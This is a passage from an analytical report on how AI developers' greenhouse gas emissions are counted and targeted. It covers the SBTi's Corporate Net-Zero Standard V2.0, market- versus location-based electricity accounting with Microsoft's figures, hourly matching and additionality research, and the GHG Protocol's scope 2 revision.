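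The complaint is valid for companies that cut their emissions early or take business from more polluting rivals. It is a weaker defence of AI developers, because most of their growth seems to be new demand. The IEA expects conventional data centres to keep growing too, so AI is not shrinking the older part of the sector. However, equal cuts leave out developers founded after the base year, such as Anthropic.

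### A later base year and a smaller cut

The formula above still works for a 2020 base year, but most companies setting targets now use a later one. The SBTi used to require them to make the full 42% cut by 2030 anyway. That meant 8.4% a year for a company starting from 2025 and 10.5% for one starting from 2026. In a technical appendix of April 2026, SBTi (2026) judged such rates to be far higher than net zero by 2050 requires, or than is technically feasible. It now spreads the cut over all the years that remain:

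Annual rate = total cut needed ÷ (net-zero year − most recent year)

Scope 1 emissions have to fall 90% by 2050. For a company starting from 2025, that is 90% ÷ 25 = 3.6% a year, which the SBTi raises to its minimum of 4.2%. Scope 2 emissions have to fall 100% by 2040, or 6.7% a year, because power grids become clean earlier in the scenarios. A company whose emissions are half scope 1 and half scope 2 has to cut the two together by 5.1% a year.

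The SBTi classed the change as "non-substantive". But according to *Navigating the SBTi's Revised Minimum Ambition*, a guide for companies by the consultancy Anthesis, the change lowers the minimum cuts required between 2025 and 2030 from 42% to 21% for scope 1, from 42% to 33% for scope 2, and from 25% to 15% for scope 3.

The effect is largest for a company that has grown. Suppose that one emitted 10 Mt in 2020 and 15 Mt in 2025, all of it scope 1:

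| Base year and rule | Minimum cut by 2030 | Limit in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 42% | 5.8 Mt |
| 2025, under the old rule | 42% | 8.7 Mt |
| 2025, under the new rule | 21% | 11.9 Mt |

Under the new rule, the company can have a valid target and still emit more in 2030 than it did in 2020. It may also emit about 9 Mt more in total over the five years than under the old rule for a 2025 base year.

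When it announced the change, SBTi (2026) argued that companies whose emissions have risen must still make up for the increase. That is true if the company keeps its 2020 base year, because the 4.2% minimum then applies from 2020 and the limit stays at 5.8 Mt. If it moves to a 2025 base year, it no longer has to make up for the earlier growth.

There is still a good case for the new rate. A 21% cut from 2025 is slightly more than the 18% in UNEP's lowest-overshoot scenario, so the SBTi is asking a company for at least as large a cut as the world as a whole now has to make. Requiring cuts of 10.5% a year might also have led many companies to set no target.

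### Validation step by step

V2.0 takes effect on 1 February 2027. Under it, a company goes through these steps:

1. It registers and learns its category. Category A includes every company with a turnover of at least €450 million or at least 1,000 staff, and medium-sized companies in high-income countries. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all have more than enough revenue to be in it. Smaller companies have fewer obligations.
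2. It calculates its emissions for a base year, which has to be the most recent year with full data. An independent auditor reviews the figures, though only to the level of "limited assurance", a lighter check than a full audit. If a merger or a correction later changes the total for any scope by 5% or more, the company has to recalculate.
3. It decides which emissions the targets cover. They must include all of scopes 1 and 2 and every category of scope 3 that makes up at least 5% of the scope 3 total. The company may leave out a few sources that it cannot influence, such as leased buildings where it has no say over energy use, but it has to publish the amount and the reason.
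4. It sets five-year targets, and its board approves them and takes responsibility for them.
5. A validation body that the SBTi recognises checks the targets against the standard. Neither the SBTi nor this body verifies the emissions data. They also check that the company has a transition plan with the required contents, but not whether the plan would work.
6. The company reports its emissions, its progress and any obstacles every year.
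7. At the end of the five years, the validation body assesses the results, and the company sets new targets from a new base year.

Validation is therefore evidence that a company's target follows the SBTi's rules. It is weaker evidence that the company's emissions figures are right, and it is not evidence that the company will meet the target.

### What changes in Version 2.0

The version in use today is V1.3.1. Companies can keep submitting targets under it until 31 January 2028, as Watson (2026), in *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*, explains for the SBTi. The two versions will therefore overlap for a year. They differ most on these points:

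| | V1.3.1 | V2.0, for a large company |
|---|---|---|
| Scopes 1 and 2 | One combined target is enough | A separate target for each |
| Length of near-term targets | 5 to 10 years | 5 years |
| Scope 3 target | Required if scope 3 is over 40% of the total | Required |
| Net-zero target | Required | Optional |
| Transition plan | Not required | Required, and public within 15 months |
| Check on results | The company's own yearly reports | Yearly reports and an assessment after five years |

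Separate targets for scope 1 and scope 2 stop a company from using cheap clean-power contracts, which lower its scope 2 emissions, to make up for rising scope 1 emissions from its own gas turbines. The SBTi also has new rules on which electricity purchases count. A company that expects its electricity use to grow by more than 20% a year must set a scope 2 emissions target rather than only a target for its share of clean power.

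For scope 1, a company can choose an absolute cut, a sector pathway or an "asset transition" target, which is a schedule for replacing equipment such as boilers and turbines. Under one version of the asset transition target, the company must confirm at the end of the cycle that it has stopped investing in new fossil-fuel equipment without carbon capture. A developer still installing gas turbines would struggle to confirm this, but it could choose the absolute cut, which limits total emissions without banning specific equipment.

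Making the net-zero target optional weakens the standard less than it appears to in the table. The SBTi already let companies set near-term targets alone, under separate criteria that V2.0 replaces. A company that chooses a net-zero target still needs near-term and long-term targets for all three scopes.

The law firm Slaughter and May reads V2.0 as no longer requiring targets consistent with 1.5°C. The introduction to V2.0 still names 1.5°C as the aim of the international effort, but the criteria refer only to "net-zero pathways". A target validated under V2.0 might therefore not be in line with 1.5°C, so for the company-level test, readers will themselves have to compare the size of the cut with the scenarios. The UN expert group's condition on lobbying is also only a recommendation in V2.0.

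### Options for scope 3

For most AI developers, the new options make the biggest difference in scope 3. V2.0 allows a company to set an absolute target for its whole value chain, set separate targets for particular categories, or aim for a growing share of suppliers or customers that have their own science-based targets. Some category targets can be for something other than limiting emissions, such as buying a growing share of low-carbon steel for construction.

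A developer can meet a supplier target even while its supply-chain emissions rise. Suppose it wants suppliers that account for 80% of its spending to commit to science-based targets by 2032. It reaches 80% but also buys four times as many processors. Even if its suppliers halve their emissions per processor, the total emissions from making its processors double. The developer still meets its target, while a competitor that did the same under an absolute target would miss it.

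A company may also combine its scope 3 targets into a single percentage, which the SBTi calls a "headline ambition". If some of the targets are about suppliers or purchases, the percentage refers to emissions the company expects to reduce or "align". A company with a 60% headline could therefore cut its emissions by much less than 60%, or even increase them. The company has to make this clear when it states the claim, but a newspaper or an investor may well shorten it to "60%".

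### Best efforts and missed targets

The SBTi now describes all targets as promises that companies pursue on a "best-efforts" basis. A company must do everything within its control or influence to meet its target, report any obstacles and explain how it is addressing them. A company that does this but still misses its target can set a new one. SBTi's *Continuing Use of Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 1.3.1* (2026) applies the same terms to targets under V1.3.1.

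The SBTi plans to require a minimum amount of progress before a company can renew its targets, but it has not yet published that minimum. The requirement would apply only from the end of a company's first cycle under V2.0. A company that now has a 2030 target and moves to V2.0 for 2030–2035 would first have to meet it in about 2035.

Until then, the main penalty for missing a target is a harder target next time. SBTi says that higher emissions at the end of a cycle lead to steeper cuts in the next one, which is partly true. Suppose the company that emitted 15 Mt in 2025 and had a limit of 11.9 Mt for 2030 reaches 20 Mt instead. It then has 20 years to cut 90%, or 4.5% a year, so it has to cut 0.9 Mt a year instead of 0.63 Mt, and its limit for 2035 is 15.5 Mt. But that limit is higher than its emissions were in 2025, and it never has to make up for the extra tonnes it emitted in between.

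The end-of-cycle assessment is still an improvement. Under V1.3.1, the SBTi judges how ambitious a target is and leaves others to find out whether the company met it. Under V2.0, a large company must publish the change in its emissions for each scope, with independent assurance, and explain any material barriers. Outsiders will be able to see in one place that a company missed its target, even if the SBTi does nothing about it.

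Under V2.0, a company may count some actions towards its target that don't change its own emissions, so meeting the target doesn't necessarily mean that it has cut those emissions. For example, if no low-carbon steel is available where a company is building a data centre, it may be able to buy certificates from a mill elsewhere. It must first have done what it can in its own supply chain and be able to show that the obstacle is external. High cost alone doesn't qualify. The company has to report such purchases separately, and it can claim only to have contributed to cleaner steelmaking.

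### Carbon credits and removals

A carbon credit represents one tonne of greenhouse gas that a project has avoided, reduced or removed from the air, compared with what would have happened without the project. Under both versions of the standard, companies cannot use credits to meet their near-term targets or subtract them from their reported emissions. This matches the UN expert group's rule. If a company misses a target, the SBTi recommends that it buy removals, but these don't count towards the target either.

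V2.0 gives credits a separate role. In a voluntary programme called Ongoing Emissions Responsibility, the SBTi will publicly recognise companies that pay for climate action outside their value chains while they are still emitting. There are three levels. The last column shows what each would take for a company that emits 15 Mt a year across all scopes, or 75 Mt over five years:

| Level | Share of emissions covered | What the company does | For 75 Mt |
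|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 1% | Buys an equal number of credits, or sets a budget at a price it chooses | 0.75 Mt of credits, or the budget |
| Advanced | 10%, including all of scopes 1 and 2 | Buys an equal number of credits, or spends $20 a tonne | 7.5 Mt of credits, or $150 million |
| Leadership | 100% | Spends $80 a tonne and covers every tonne with credits | $6 billion and 75 Mt of credits |

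The Advanced row assumes that scopes 1 and 2 make up no more than a tenth of the company's emissions. The levels differ greatly, so a company that advertises its recognition without naming the level tells readers very little. At the Leadership level, companies can spend leftover money on things such as research or help for communities harmed by climate change. They cannot count the emissions that customers supposedly avoid by using their products, which rules out a claim AI developers often make.

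A company new to the SBTi can join without any record of progress. To be recognised again in a later cycle, it must show substantial progress towards its own targets, which should keep companies from using the programme as a long-term substitute for cutting emissions.

The SBTi intends to make part of this compulsory for large companies from 2035. They would have to pay for removals equal to 1% of their emissions that year, rising in a straight line to 100% by their net-zero year. At least a tenth of the removals for long-lived gases such as carbon dioxide would have to last for centuries or longer, and that share would also rise to 100%. The company with 15 Mt a year would need 150,000 tonnes of removals in 2035, at least 15,000 tonnes of them long-lasting. These figures are only illustrative because the SBTi will review them for Version 3.

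Removals count in full only when a company reaches net zero, and how long they store the carbon matters. A forest can burn down and release its carbon within decades, while much of the carbon dioxide from a gas turbine stays in the air for centuries. The NewClimate Institute objected that the November 2025 draft let companies balance fossil emissions with short-lived storage. The SBTi changed this in the final text, which allows only long-lived removals to balance carbon dioxide emissions. It still plans to ask for evidence on whether contracts or financial guarantees could make shorter-lived storage equivalent.

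### Flexibility and comparison

Hans and Mooldijk of NewClimate call V2.0 a mature framework and welcome its assessment of progress, but they object to the number of options it gives companies. Two companies with similar businesses could set targets so different that outsiders would struggle to compare them, and both would get the same validation. They also know of little evidence that targets for the share of suppliers or customers reduce emissions. In their view, the SBTi should single out the best companies, but it risks becoming a campaign to get many companies started.

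Hans and Mooldijk give an example from V1.3, under which the SBTi validated the 2030 and 2050 targets of Shein, the ultra-fast-fashion company, as consistent with 1.5°C. They consider Shein's climate strategy much less credible than H&M's, but the validation put both companies in the same class. The example supports their point about validation, but it also shows that the problem existed before V2.0 added more options.

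The SBTi's chair, Francesco Starace, explains the flexibility in the foreword to V2.0. He writes that companies set targets in good faith, then found that meeting them depended on suppliers they could not control, technology not yet available at scale, and investment cycles that did not fit the target dates. He argues that a standard that ignored these barriers would serve neither the companies nor the climate. Watson adds that companies differ in how much influence they have over their value chains, so a single method would suit few of them. The SBTi wants the more than 11,000 companies with validated targets to stay when their targets come up for renewal. The trade publication Trellis describes the new strategy as a shift from enforcing rules to being a more business-friendly "transformation partner".

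AI developers face these barriers too. Anthropic, for example, cannot decide how a chip factory in Taiwan gets its power. But the SBTi could have allowed for this without treating such different targets as equivalent, perhaps by giving absolute targets and supplier targets different labels, much as it has three levels of recognition for carbon credits. For now, a reader comparing two "SBTi-validated" developers also needs to know the type of target, the base year and the version of the standard, all of which companies have to publish.

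Companies may soon have another standard to choose from. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published guidelines on net zero in 2022 and was still turning them into a formal standard in June 2026. Starace expects the ISO standard to complement V2.0 and to appeal to companies that are just starting on net zero.

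## How electricity emissions are counted

A company needs a figure for its current emissions before it can set a target, and there are two methods of calculating that figure for electricity. Emissions from Microsoft's electricity use in its 2025 fiscal year were 12.03 Mt of CO2e by one method and 2.71 Mt by the other. Since 2015 the GHG Protocol has required companies that buy power under contracts to report both figures, but they can choose which one to use for their targets.

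### The two methods

The location-based method ignores what a company has bought and looks only at where it uses power:

Location-based emissions = electricity used × average emissions rate of the local grid

A company with data centres on several grids does this for each one and adds up the results. The market-based method starts from the company's contracts:

Market-based emissions = (electricity under contract × emissions rate of the contracted plants) + (remaining electricity × emissions rate of the remaining supply)

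Wind, solar and nuclear plants have an emission rate of zero under scope 2, which covers only emissions from generating the power. A data centre that uses 1 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh has location-based emissions of 0.4 Mt. If its owner has contracts for 800,000 MWh of wind power, and the remaining supply emits 0.5 tonnes per MWh, the data centre's market-based emissions are 200,000 × 0.5 tonnes, or 0.1 Mt.

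The residual mix is the electricity left after some buyers have claimed clean power, so it is dirtier than the grid average. If a grid generates 100 TWh and emits 24 Mt, its average is 0.24 tonnes per MWh. If some buyers claim 20 TWh of wind power, all 24 Mt come from the other 80 TWh, which average 0.3 tonnes per MWh. If the other customers still use the grid average, they report only 19.2 Mt, and 4.8 Mt go unreported. The current rules allow this where no one publishes a residual mix, as in much of the world.

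### Power contracts and certificates

Once a wind farm feeds power into the grid, nobody can trace it to a particular customer. A registry therefore issues the wind farm a certificate for each megawatt-hour, called a renewable energy certificate in the United States and a guarantee of origin in Europe. Whoever holds it can claim the clean power by cancelling the certificate so that nobody else can use it.

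Large technology companies often get their certificates through a power purchase agreement (PPA), a contract to buy a plant's output for perhaps 10 to 20 years. Under a physical PPA the company buys the power itself. Under a virtual PPA the plant sells its power on the open market, and the two sides settle the difference from an agreed price:

Payment to the plant = (agreed price − market price) × electricity generated

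With an agreed price of $50 per MWh, the company pays $10 when the market price is $40 and receives $15 when it is $65. The plant earns $50 either way. A developer can borrow against that steady income to build the plant. The company usually gets the certificates too, which are called "bundled" because they come with the power contract.

An unbundled certificate is one that a company buys separately from the power. It may come from a hydroelectric dam that opened decades ago and would run whether or not anyone bought its certificates. Buying the certificate still lowers the company's market-based emissions, but it makes the residual mix dirtier for everyone else. Reported emissions move from one customer to others while the power plants run as before.

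### Microsoft's two figures

Microsoft bought unbundled certificates on a large scale until February 2025, when it stopped buying the short-term kind, which it calls "spot" certificates. It also left them out of its accounts for the whole fiscal year, which ran from July 2024 to June 2025. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) gives the figures before and after:

| Fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
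|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 23.6 TWh | 29.8 TWh | 37.0 TWh |
| Location-based emissions | 8.08 Mt | 9.96 Mt | 12.03 Mt |
| Market-based emissions | 0.39 Mt | 0.26 Mt | 2.71 Mt |
| "Direct" renewable share | 59% | 78% | 100% |

In 2025 Microsoft's electricity use rose by 24% and its location-based emissions rose by 21%, so its average location-based emissions fell slightly, to 0.32 tonnes per MWh. Its market-based emissions rose more than tenfold, and nearly all of that increase must have come from the change in certificates.

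The "direct" share can be used to estimate how much spot certificates lowered reported emissions. It covers on-site generation, long-term contracts and the renewable part of some grids' ordinary supply, but not spot certificates. In 2024 Microsoft matched all its electricity with renewable purchases, but the direct share was only 78%, so spot certificates must have covered at least 22% of its electricity, or about 6.6 TWh. At the company's average grid emissions rate for that year, this electricity would account for about 2.2 Mt. Without the certificates, Microsoft would have reported about 2.4 Mt for 2024 instead of 0.26 Mt. The estimate is rough because grids differ, but it suggests that the reported figure was low largely because of spot certificates.

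The 2.71 Mt is harder to explain than it looks. Microsoft matched 34.5 of its 37.0 TWh with renewable power in 2025, which leaves 2.49 TWh. Dividing 2.71 Mt by 2.49 TWh gives 1.09 tonnes per MWh, more than a typical coal plant emits. The regional figures point to a likely reason:

| Region, fiscal 2025 | Electricity used | Location-based | Market-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 5.5 TWh | 3.14 Mt | 2.05 Mt |
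| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 10.0 TWh | 2.54 Mt | 0.62 Mt |
| Latin America | 0.7 TWh | 0.08 Mt | 0.03 Mt |
| North America | 20.9 TWh | 6.27 Mt | 0.001 Mt |

Asia's location-based rate is 0.57 tonnes per MWh. At that rate, its market-based emissions correspond to about 3.6 TWh of electricity not covered by clean power contracts, which is more than the supposed gap for the whole company. Microsoft probably has more renewable power under contract in some markets than it uses there, and counts the surplus in its worldwide total. Because Microsoft matches power within each market for its emissions accounts, a surplus in Texas can raise that total without lowering the scope 2 emissions of a data centre in Singapore. The fact sheet doesn't explain this, but it does note that the matched total is used for both the company's renewable power targets and its scope 2 accounts.

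This also explains how Microsoft could report 100% direct renewable electricity and 2.71 Mt of market-based emissions for the same year. The percentage is based on worldwide totals, and about 2.5 TWh of the renewable electricity included appears to have been in the grid supply anyway.

Microsoft deserves some credit for giving up a cheap way of keeping its reported emissions near zero and saying it would put the money into long-term contracts and other investments with more effect. Its direct share rose from 59% to 100% in two years while its electricity use grew by 57%, although a new method for counting the grid's renewable share may have contributed to the rise in direct share.

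The location-based figure also has weaknesses. Microsoft used grid data from 2023 for the United States and from 2022 for much of the rest of the world, so its figure may overstate emissions where grids have since become cleaner. A company that paid for a large new wind farm would also see little change in its location-based emissions, because the wind farm's output is averaged across everyone on the grid. For the company-level test, the location-based figure is still the better check on whether growth has outpaced the clean-up of the grids. The market-based figure is useful only alongside a list of what the company bought.

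### Renewable over a year, gas at night

Even a good long-term contract doesn't mean that clean power is available whenever a data centre needs it. For example, a data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts (MW) uses 2,400 MWh a day. If its owner has a contract with a solar farm that produces 300 MW for eight hours a day, the farm also generates 2,400 MWh. The data centre is then "100% renewable" over a day or a year of such days, even though the farm produces nothing for the other 16 hours of each day.

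For those eight hours the solar farm produces three times what the data centre uses, and 1,600 MWh go to other customers. For the other sixteen hours the data centre takes 1,600 MWh from the grid. If gas plants supply that electricity at 0.4 tonnes per MWh, they emit 640 tonnes every night, but the owner's market-based emissions are still zero.

Hourly matching counts clean power only up to what the company uses in the same hour:

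Hourly score = sum over all hours of the smaller of (clean power, power used) ÷ total power used

In the example, the score is 800 ÷ 2,400, or 33%. The owner could raise it with batteries, wind farms that produce at night, or a contract with a nuclear or geothermal plant. The owner could also move flexible work, such as some model training, to sunny hours. Buying more solar power would not raise the score, because the data centre already has more than it can use at midday.

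In 2024 Google bought enough renewable power to match all its electricity use over the year, but by its own hourly count only 66% of that electricity was carbon-free, even including clean power already on the grid. Google's *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) explains that the company tracks this with granular certificates, which record the hour of generation.

### Whether a purchase adds clean power

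A purchase of clean power is "additional" if it causes new clean power plants to be built. Neither annual nor hourly matching by itself shows whether this happened. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the purchase, so researchers either study project finances or model whole power systems.

Gillenwater, Lu and Fischlein (2014), in *Additionality of wind energy investments in the U.S. voluntary green power market*, modelled the finances of American wind projects with and without income from voluntary certificates. They concluded that this income was unlikely to have changed investors' decisions because it was too small and uncertain. A long-term PPA is more likely to make a difference because it can secure a loan, but signing one doesn't prove that the project needed it, since a developer with a profitable site may have had several other buyers.

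In *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues (2022) examined how these certificates affect the emissions companies report. The 115 companies they studied, all with science-based targets, reported a 31% fall in their combined scope 2 emissions between 2015 and 2019. Without the certificates, the fall was about 10%, which was too slow for the 1.5°C goal. The comparison assumes that certificates cut no emissions, which is close to the truth for cheap ones but may understate the effect of some others.

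In models of power systems, hourly matching cuts emissions more than looser rules do, but it costs more. In *Minimizing emissions from grid-based hydrogen production in the United States*, Ricks, Xu and Jenkins (2023) modelled hydrogen plants, which, like data centres, are large new users of electricity. They simulated which power plants investors would build in the western United States up to 2030 under different rules. Under loose rules, hydrogen made with grid power could cause more emissions than hydrogen made from natural gas. Requiring new, local clean power in every hour cut emissions to the level of a plant with its own wind and solar farms, and added less than $1 per kilogram to the cost of hydrogen. Data centres would find the same rule harder to meet because they can't shut down as easily as hydrogen plants when the wind drops.

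Xu and colleagues (2024) applied a similar model to ordinary corporate buyers in *System-level impacts of voluntary carbon-free electricity procurement strategies*. Annual matching had little or no effect on long-run emissions because wind and solar were cheap enough that most of the plants companies bought from would have been built anyway. Hourly matching had a larger effect because buyers had to pay for clean power in the hours when it was scarce, but it cost them considerably more.

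Most of that cost comes from matching the last few hours. In a 2022 study of European grids, Riepin and Brown of the Technical University of Berlin found that a buyer using wind, solar and batteries could match 90–95% of its use hour by hour for only slightly more than annual matching costs. Above 95% the cost rose steeply, unless the buyer could get long-duration storage or clean power plants that run on demand. A rule requiring 90% would therefore capture much of the benefit and be far easier to meet than one requiring 100%.

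These results depend on an assumption about additionality, as Giovanniello, Cybulsky and colleagues (2024) showed for hydrogen production in Texas and Florida in *The influence of additionality and time-matching requirements on the emissions from grid-connected hydrogen production*. If the buyer's clean plants took the place of other planned clean plants, annual matching led to high emissions and hourly matching to much lower emissions. If the buyer's plants were added to everything investors would otherwise build, annual matching could also keep emissions low. The case for hourly matching is therefore strongest where sites, grid connections or demand limit the number of clean plants, so that one company's purchase leaves fewer for others. That seems the more realistic assumption for AI developers, given how scarce grid connections now are in the United States.

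### Matching hours or counting avoided emissions

Google and other supporters of hourly matching argue that an emissions account should describe the power a company could actually have used, and that a figure implying a data centre ran on solar power at midnight misleads investors and customers. An hourly rule would also reward what a clean grid will need most, such as storage and power plants that can run in any weather. Annual matching gives companies no reason to pay extra for these.

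Supporters acknowledge that the rule would be harder to follow. In an open letter published in June by the Clean Air Task Force, or CATF (2026), signatories call the difficulty a strength because it would make companies' progress more credible and easier to tell apart. They would also let companies report the wider effects of their investments, but separately and without weakening the emissions inventory.

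Amazon and Meta prefer to start from those wider effects. In 2022 they helped to found the Emissions First Partnership, a group of companies that wants to measure how much a purchase changes the emissions of the power system:

Net effect = (electricity used × emissions it causes per MWh) − (clean power added × emissions it avoids per MWh)

These rates are marginal, meaning they describe the plants that run more or less in response to a change in supply or demand, and they can differ a lot from the grid average. Suppose the data centre in the example causes 0.4 tonnes per MWh, or 960 tonnes a day. If its owner pays for a solar farm on a coal-heavy grid, where each MWh avoids 0.8 tonnes, the farm needs to generate only 1,200 MWh a day to avoid the same amount. The solar farm could be in India and the data centre in Virginia. Carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it is emitted, so on this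 view it makes little sense to buy an expensive battery in Virginia while coal plants elsewhere are easier to displace.

This is a serious argument, and hourly matching does have a real fault. A company can reach a high hourly score by contracting with existing clean plants near its data centre, which may hardly change the power system. In the earlier solar example, the surplus 1,600 MWh might also displace gas during the day and avoid as many emissions as the gas plants produce at night, but the hourly score would not count those avoided emissions.

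Yet avoided emissions depend even more heavily on additionality. If an Indian developer would have built the solar farm anyway, the purchase avoided nothing, and the company has subtracted 960 tonnes a day that it did cause. The company can also choose the method and baseline for estimating avoided emissions, whereas a meter records its hourly power use. Such estimates are therefore useful for deciding where to invest but are a poor substitute for a count of the company's own emissions. The test drawn from Goal 13 is whether those emissions are falling, and a solar farm in India doesn't reduce the emissions of a gas plant in Virginia.

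Apple, Amazon and Schneider Electric were also among the companies that warned the GHG Protocol that tougher rules would slow the corporate energy transition. They fear that some buyers will stop buying clean power if they find hourly matching too expensive or complicated. The harm to the climate would again depend on additionality. It could be large if those buyers' PPAs have been financing plants that would not otherwise exist, but would be small if annual matching causes few new plants to be built.

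### The revision of the GHG Protocol

The GHG Protocol has been trying to settle the dispute since 2022, when it began revising its scope 2 rules. A working group of about 45 experts drafted the changes. In July 2025 the organisation's standards board voted 10 to 1 to release them for public comment (GHG Protocol, *Scope 2 Standard Advances*, 2025). The board left avoided emissions to separate work.

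The consultation ran from 20 October 2025 until the end of January 2026. According to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), the proposal kept both methods but tightened the market-based one. Large companies would have to match certificates with their electricity use hour by hour. The clean power would have to be plausibly deliverable to the company's site, so Norwegian hydropower could no longer cover a data centre in a country with no adequate grid link to Norway. For electricity without a contract, a company would have to use the residual mix or, if none was available, the emissions rate of fossil fuel plants. This would end the double counting that grid averages allow.

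Most organisations would have been exempt from hourly matching because of their size. Larger ones without hourly meter readings could have estimated them from typical patterns of use, and a "legacy clause" could have protected existing long-term contracts.

Nearly 1,100 responses came in from 56 countries. The GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) breaks down the 909 ratings of hourly matching, on a scale from 1 to 5:

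| Respondents | Number | Support (4–5) | Neutral (3) | Little or no support (1–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 909 | 22% | 7% | 70% |
| Companies | 429 | 12% | 7% | 82% |
| Energy suppliers and utilities | 81 | 26% | 12% | 62% |
| Non-profits | 71 | 49% | 6% | 45% |
| Academics | 31 | 48% | 6% | 45% |
| Data and software providers | 21 | 81% | 0% | 19% |

Among opponents, 87% worried that the rule would discourage companies from buying clean power, and 86% cited the administrative burden. Most opponents wanted hourly matching to be optional. Among supporters, 96% said hourly matching would better reflect how grids work, for instance by stopping companies from claiming to use solar power at night.

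The respondents were self-selected, so they are not a representative sample of companies or the public. Companies would bear the cost of the rule, and software firms could sell them the tools to comply. Academics and non-profits have less money at stake, so the split among them is better evidence that the question is open. Some critics wanted a stricter rule because the proposal did not require the clean plants to be new, whereas the studies that favour hourly matching usually assume they are.

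Tim Mohin, who leads the GHG Protocol, told Trellis that "the plurality of the respondents want a more rigorous standard". His claim is hard to reconcile with the ratings for hourly matching, but it better fits the feedback on other changes, such as the new rules on the residual mix and on fossil fuel rates, which many respondents supported.

In July 2026 the board looked for a way to satisfy both sides. The GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), a summary of the meeting, sets out two theories of how companies' purchases can reduce the grid's emissions. Under the "three pillars" theory, clean power should be new, local and matched in time to consumption, so that demand pays for plants where and when they are needed. Under the "market expansion" theory, annual matching with few or no geographic limits attracts more buyers and so more money for renewable power.

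In an informal, non-binding poll, a large majority of the members backed developing two market-based figures, one for each theory, with different rules about what companies may claim. The board also has to decide whether companies must report both figures, only the stricter one, or neither. For the data centre with the solar contract, the strict figure could be 640 tonnes a day and the broad one zero. If reporting the strict figure is optional, a company with such a contract would probably advertise the broad one.

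The board discussed a reporting structure that would put avoided emissions in a statement of impact, separate from the market-based statement. Respondents to another consultation broadly supported both statements. Under this structure, Amazon and Meta could report the effect of a solar farm in India without subtracting it from the emissions of a data centre in Virginia.

Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported plans for a second consultation later in 2026 and a new standard in 2027. That date may slip, since the working group was not due to meet until September to reconcile the comments. Until a new standard takes effect, the 2015 rules still allow annual matching.

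### The SBTi's rules for electricity

Companies that want a validated target will face some stricter rules sooner, under Version 2.0 of the SBTi standard. It bases the size of the required cut on a company's location-based emissions. For Microsoft's fiscal 2025, that would mean starting from 12.03 Mt instead of 2.71 Mt. Companies can count clean power contracts towards the target, but have to report them separately.

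A company can set a target for its scope 2 emissions or for its share of low-carbon electricity, which includes nuclear power and power from fossil fuel plants with carbon capture. The emissions target becomes compulsory once the company's electricity use grows by 20% a year. A large AI developer could easily exceed that rate, since Microsoft's electricity use grew by 24% in fiscal 2025.

To count towards a target, the contracts and certificates must meet several conditions:

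- **Place.** The power must come from the same "deliverability region" as the data centre, meaning an area within which the grid can deliver it. A company can use a neighbouring region if it has rights to the transmission link, or if it signs a PPA with a new plant to cover sites in several connected regions.
- **Age.** The plant must have started up or been re-equipped within the past 15 years, although a PPA that begins within three years of the plant's opening can run longer.
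- **Time.** Generation must fall within 12 months of the electricity use. Hourly matching is not compulsory.
- **Existing contracts.** Long-term contracts signed before the standard takes effect can keep covering the places they cover now, until they come up for renewal.

Unbundled certificates are still allowed if they meet these conditions. The age limit excludes the decades-old dam unless its owner has re-equipped it, but a company could buy certificates from a ten-year-old wind farm that would run anyway. The SBTi therefore excludes some of the weakest purchases but does not require proof that each certificate pays for new power.

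There is an exception for places where a company cannot get enough clean power. Singapore, for example, has little room for wind or solar farms. A company with a data centre there could buy clean power from another system while the shortage lasts, provided it also works to bring new supply to the region.

A company can't apply electricity certificates to emissions from its own gas turbines, such as xAI's in Memphis, because a certificate must be for the same kind of energy. The company must first cut those emissions at the site as far as feasible. If its gas comes from a shared grid, it may then use certificates for biomethane, a gas made from organic waste. Companies can't meet their targets with reductions calculated from a hypothetical scenario, so the avoided emissions that Amazon and Meta want to measure wouldn't count.

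The standard requires large companies to calculate how much of their electricity they match hour by hour, on every grid where they use at least 10 gigawatt-hours a year. That is a steady load of only 1.1 MW, so the requirement would cover nearly any data centre of the kind AI developers use. An independent auditor must check the percentage. Companies can also ask for public recognition if they reach 50% in each year until 2030, 75% until 2035 and 90% after that. Google's 66% for 2024 would meet the first threshold if the SBTi counted it in the same way.

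However, companies only have to publish the hourly percentage with the assessment at the end of the five-year target period. For a company that starts in 2027, the first compulsory figure may not appear until about 2032.

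## Emissions from chips, construction and rented computing

Contracts for clean power can bring the reported emissions from a data centre's electricity close to zero, but they don't change the emissions from making its servers or pouring its concrete. These are scope 3 emissions, which a company can't meter itself because they occur at other companies. It has to estimate them, and different methods can give very different results.

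### Estimates from spending and from suppliers

The simplest method starts from the company's purchases:

Emissions = money spent × average emissions per dollar in the supplier's industry

Suppose a cloud company spends $1 billion on servers, and the industry emits 0.2 kg of CO2e per dollar of sales. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of 200,000 tonnes. If a shortage doubles the price of the same servers, the estimate doubles too, though the factories emit no more. If the company switches to a manufacturer that runs on wind power and buys the servers for the same price, the estimate stays the same.

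A better method uses the supplier's own emissions per dollar of revenue. This gives the buyer credit for choosing a cleaner supplier, but it applies the same rate to everything the supplier sells, so a dollar spent on an AI processor counts the same as a dollar spent on a gaming graphics card. The most detailed method is a life-cycle assessment, which adds up the materials and energy that go into a particular product.

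Microsoft uses all three. Where it has neither a life-cycle assessment nor supplier data, it uses British government emission factors from a table dated March 2014, adjusted for inflation and exchange rates. It uses supplier data to calculate 78% of its emissions from capital goods, such as servers and buildings, and 60% of its emissions from other purchased goods and services. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, the shares are about 7% and 2%, according to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Alphabet's 2025 figures. The two companies probably define the shares differently, since Alphabet also uses data on suppliers' manufacturing processes in its life-cycle models.

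Companies recalculate emissions for earlier years when a method or a supplier's data improves, so that the figures stay comparable over time. Microsoft has revised its past figures for capital goods to reflect newer supplier data. It has also revised those for purchased goods, partly because it bought the games company Activision Blizzard.

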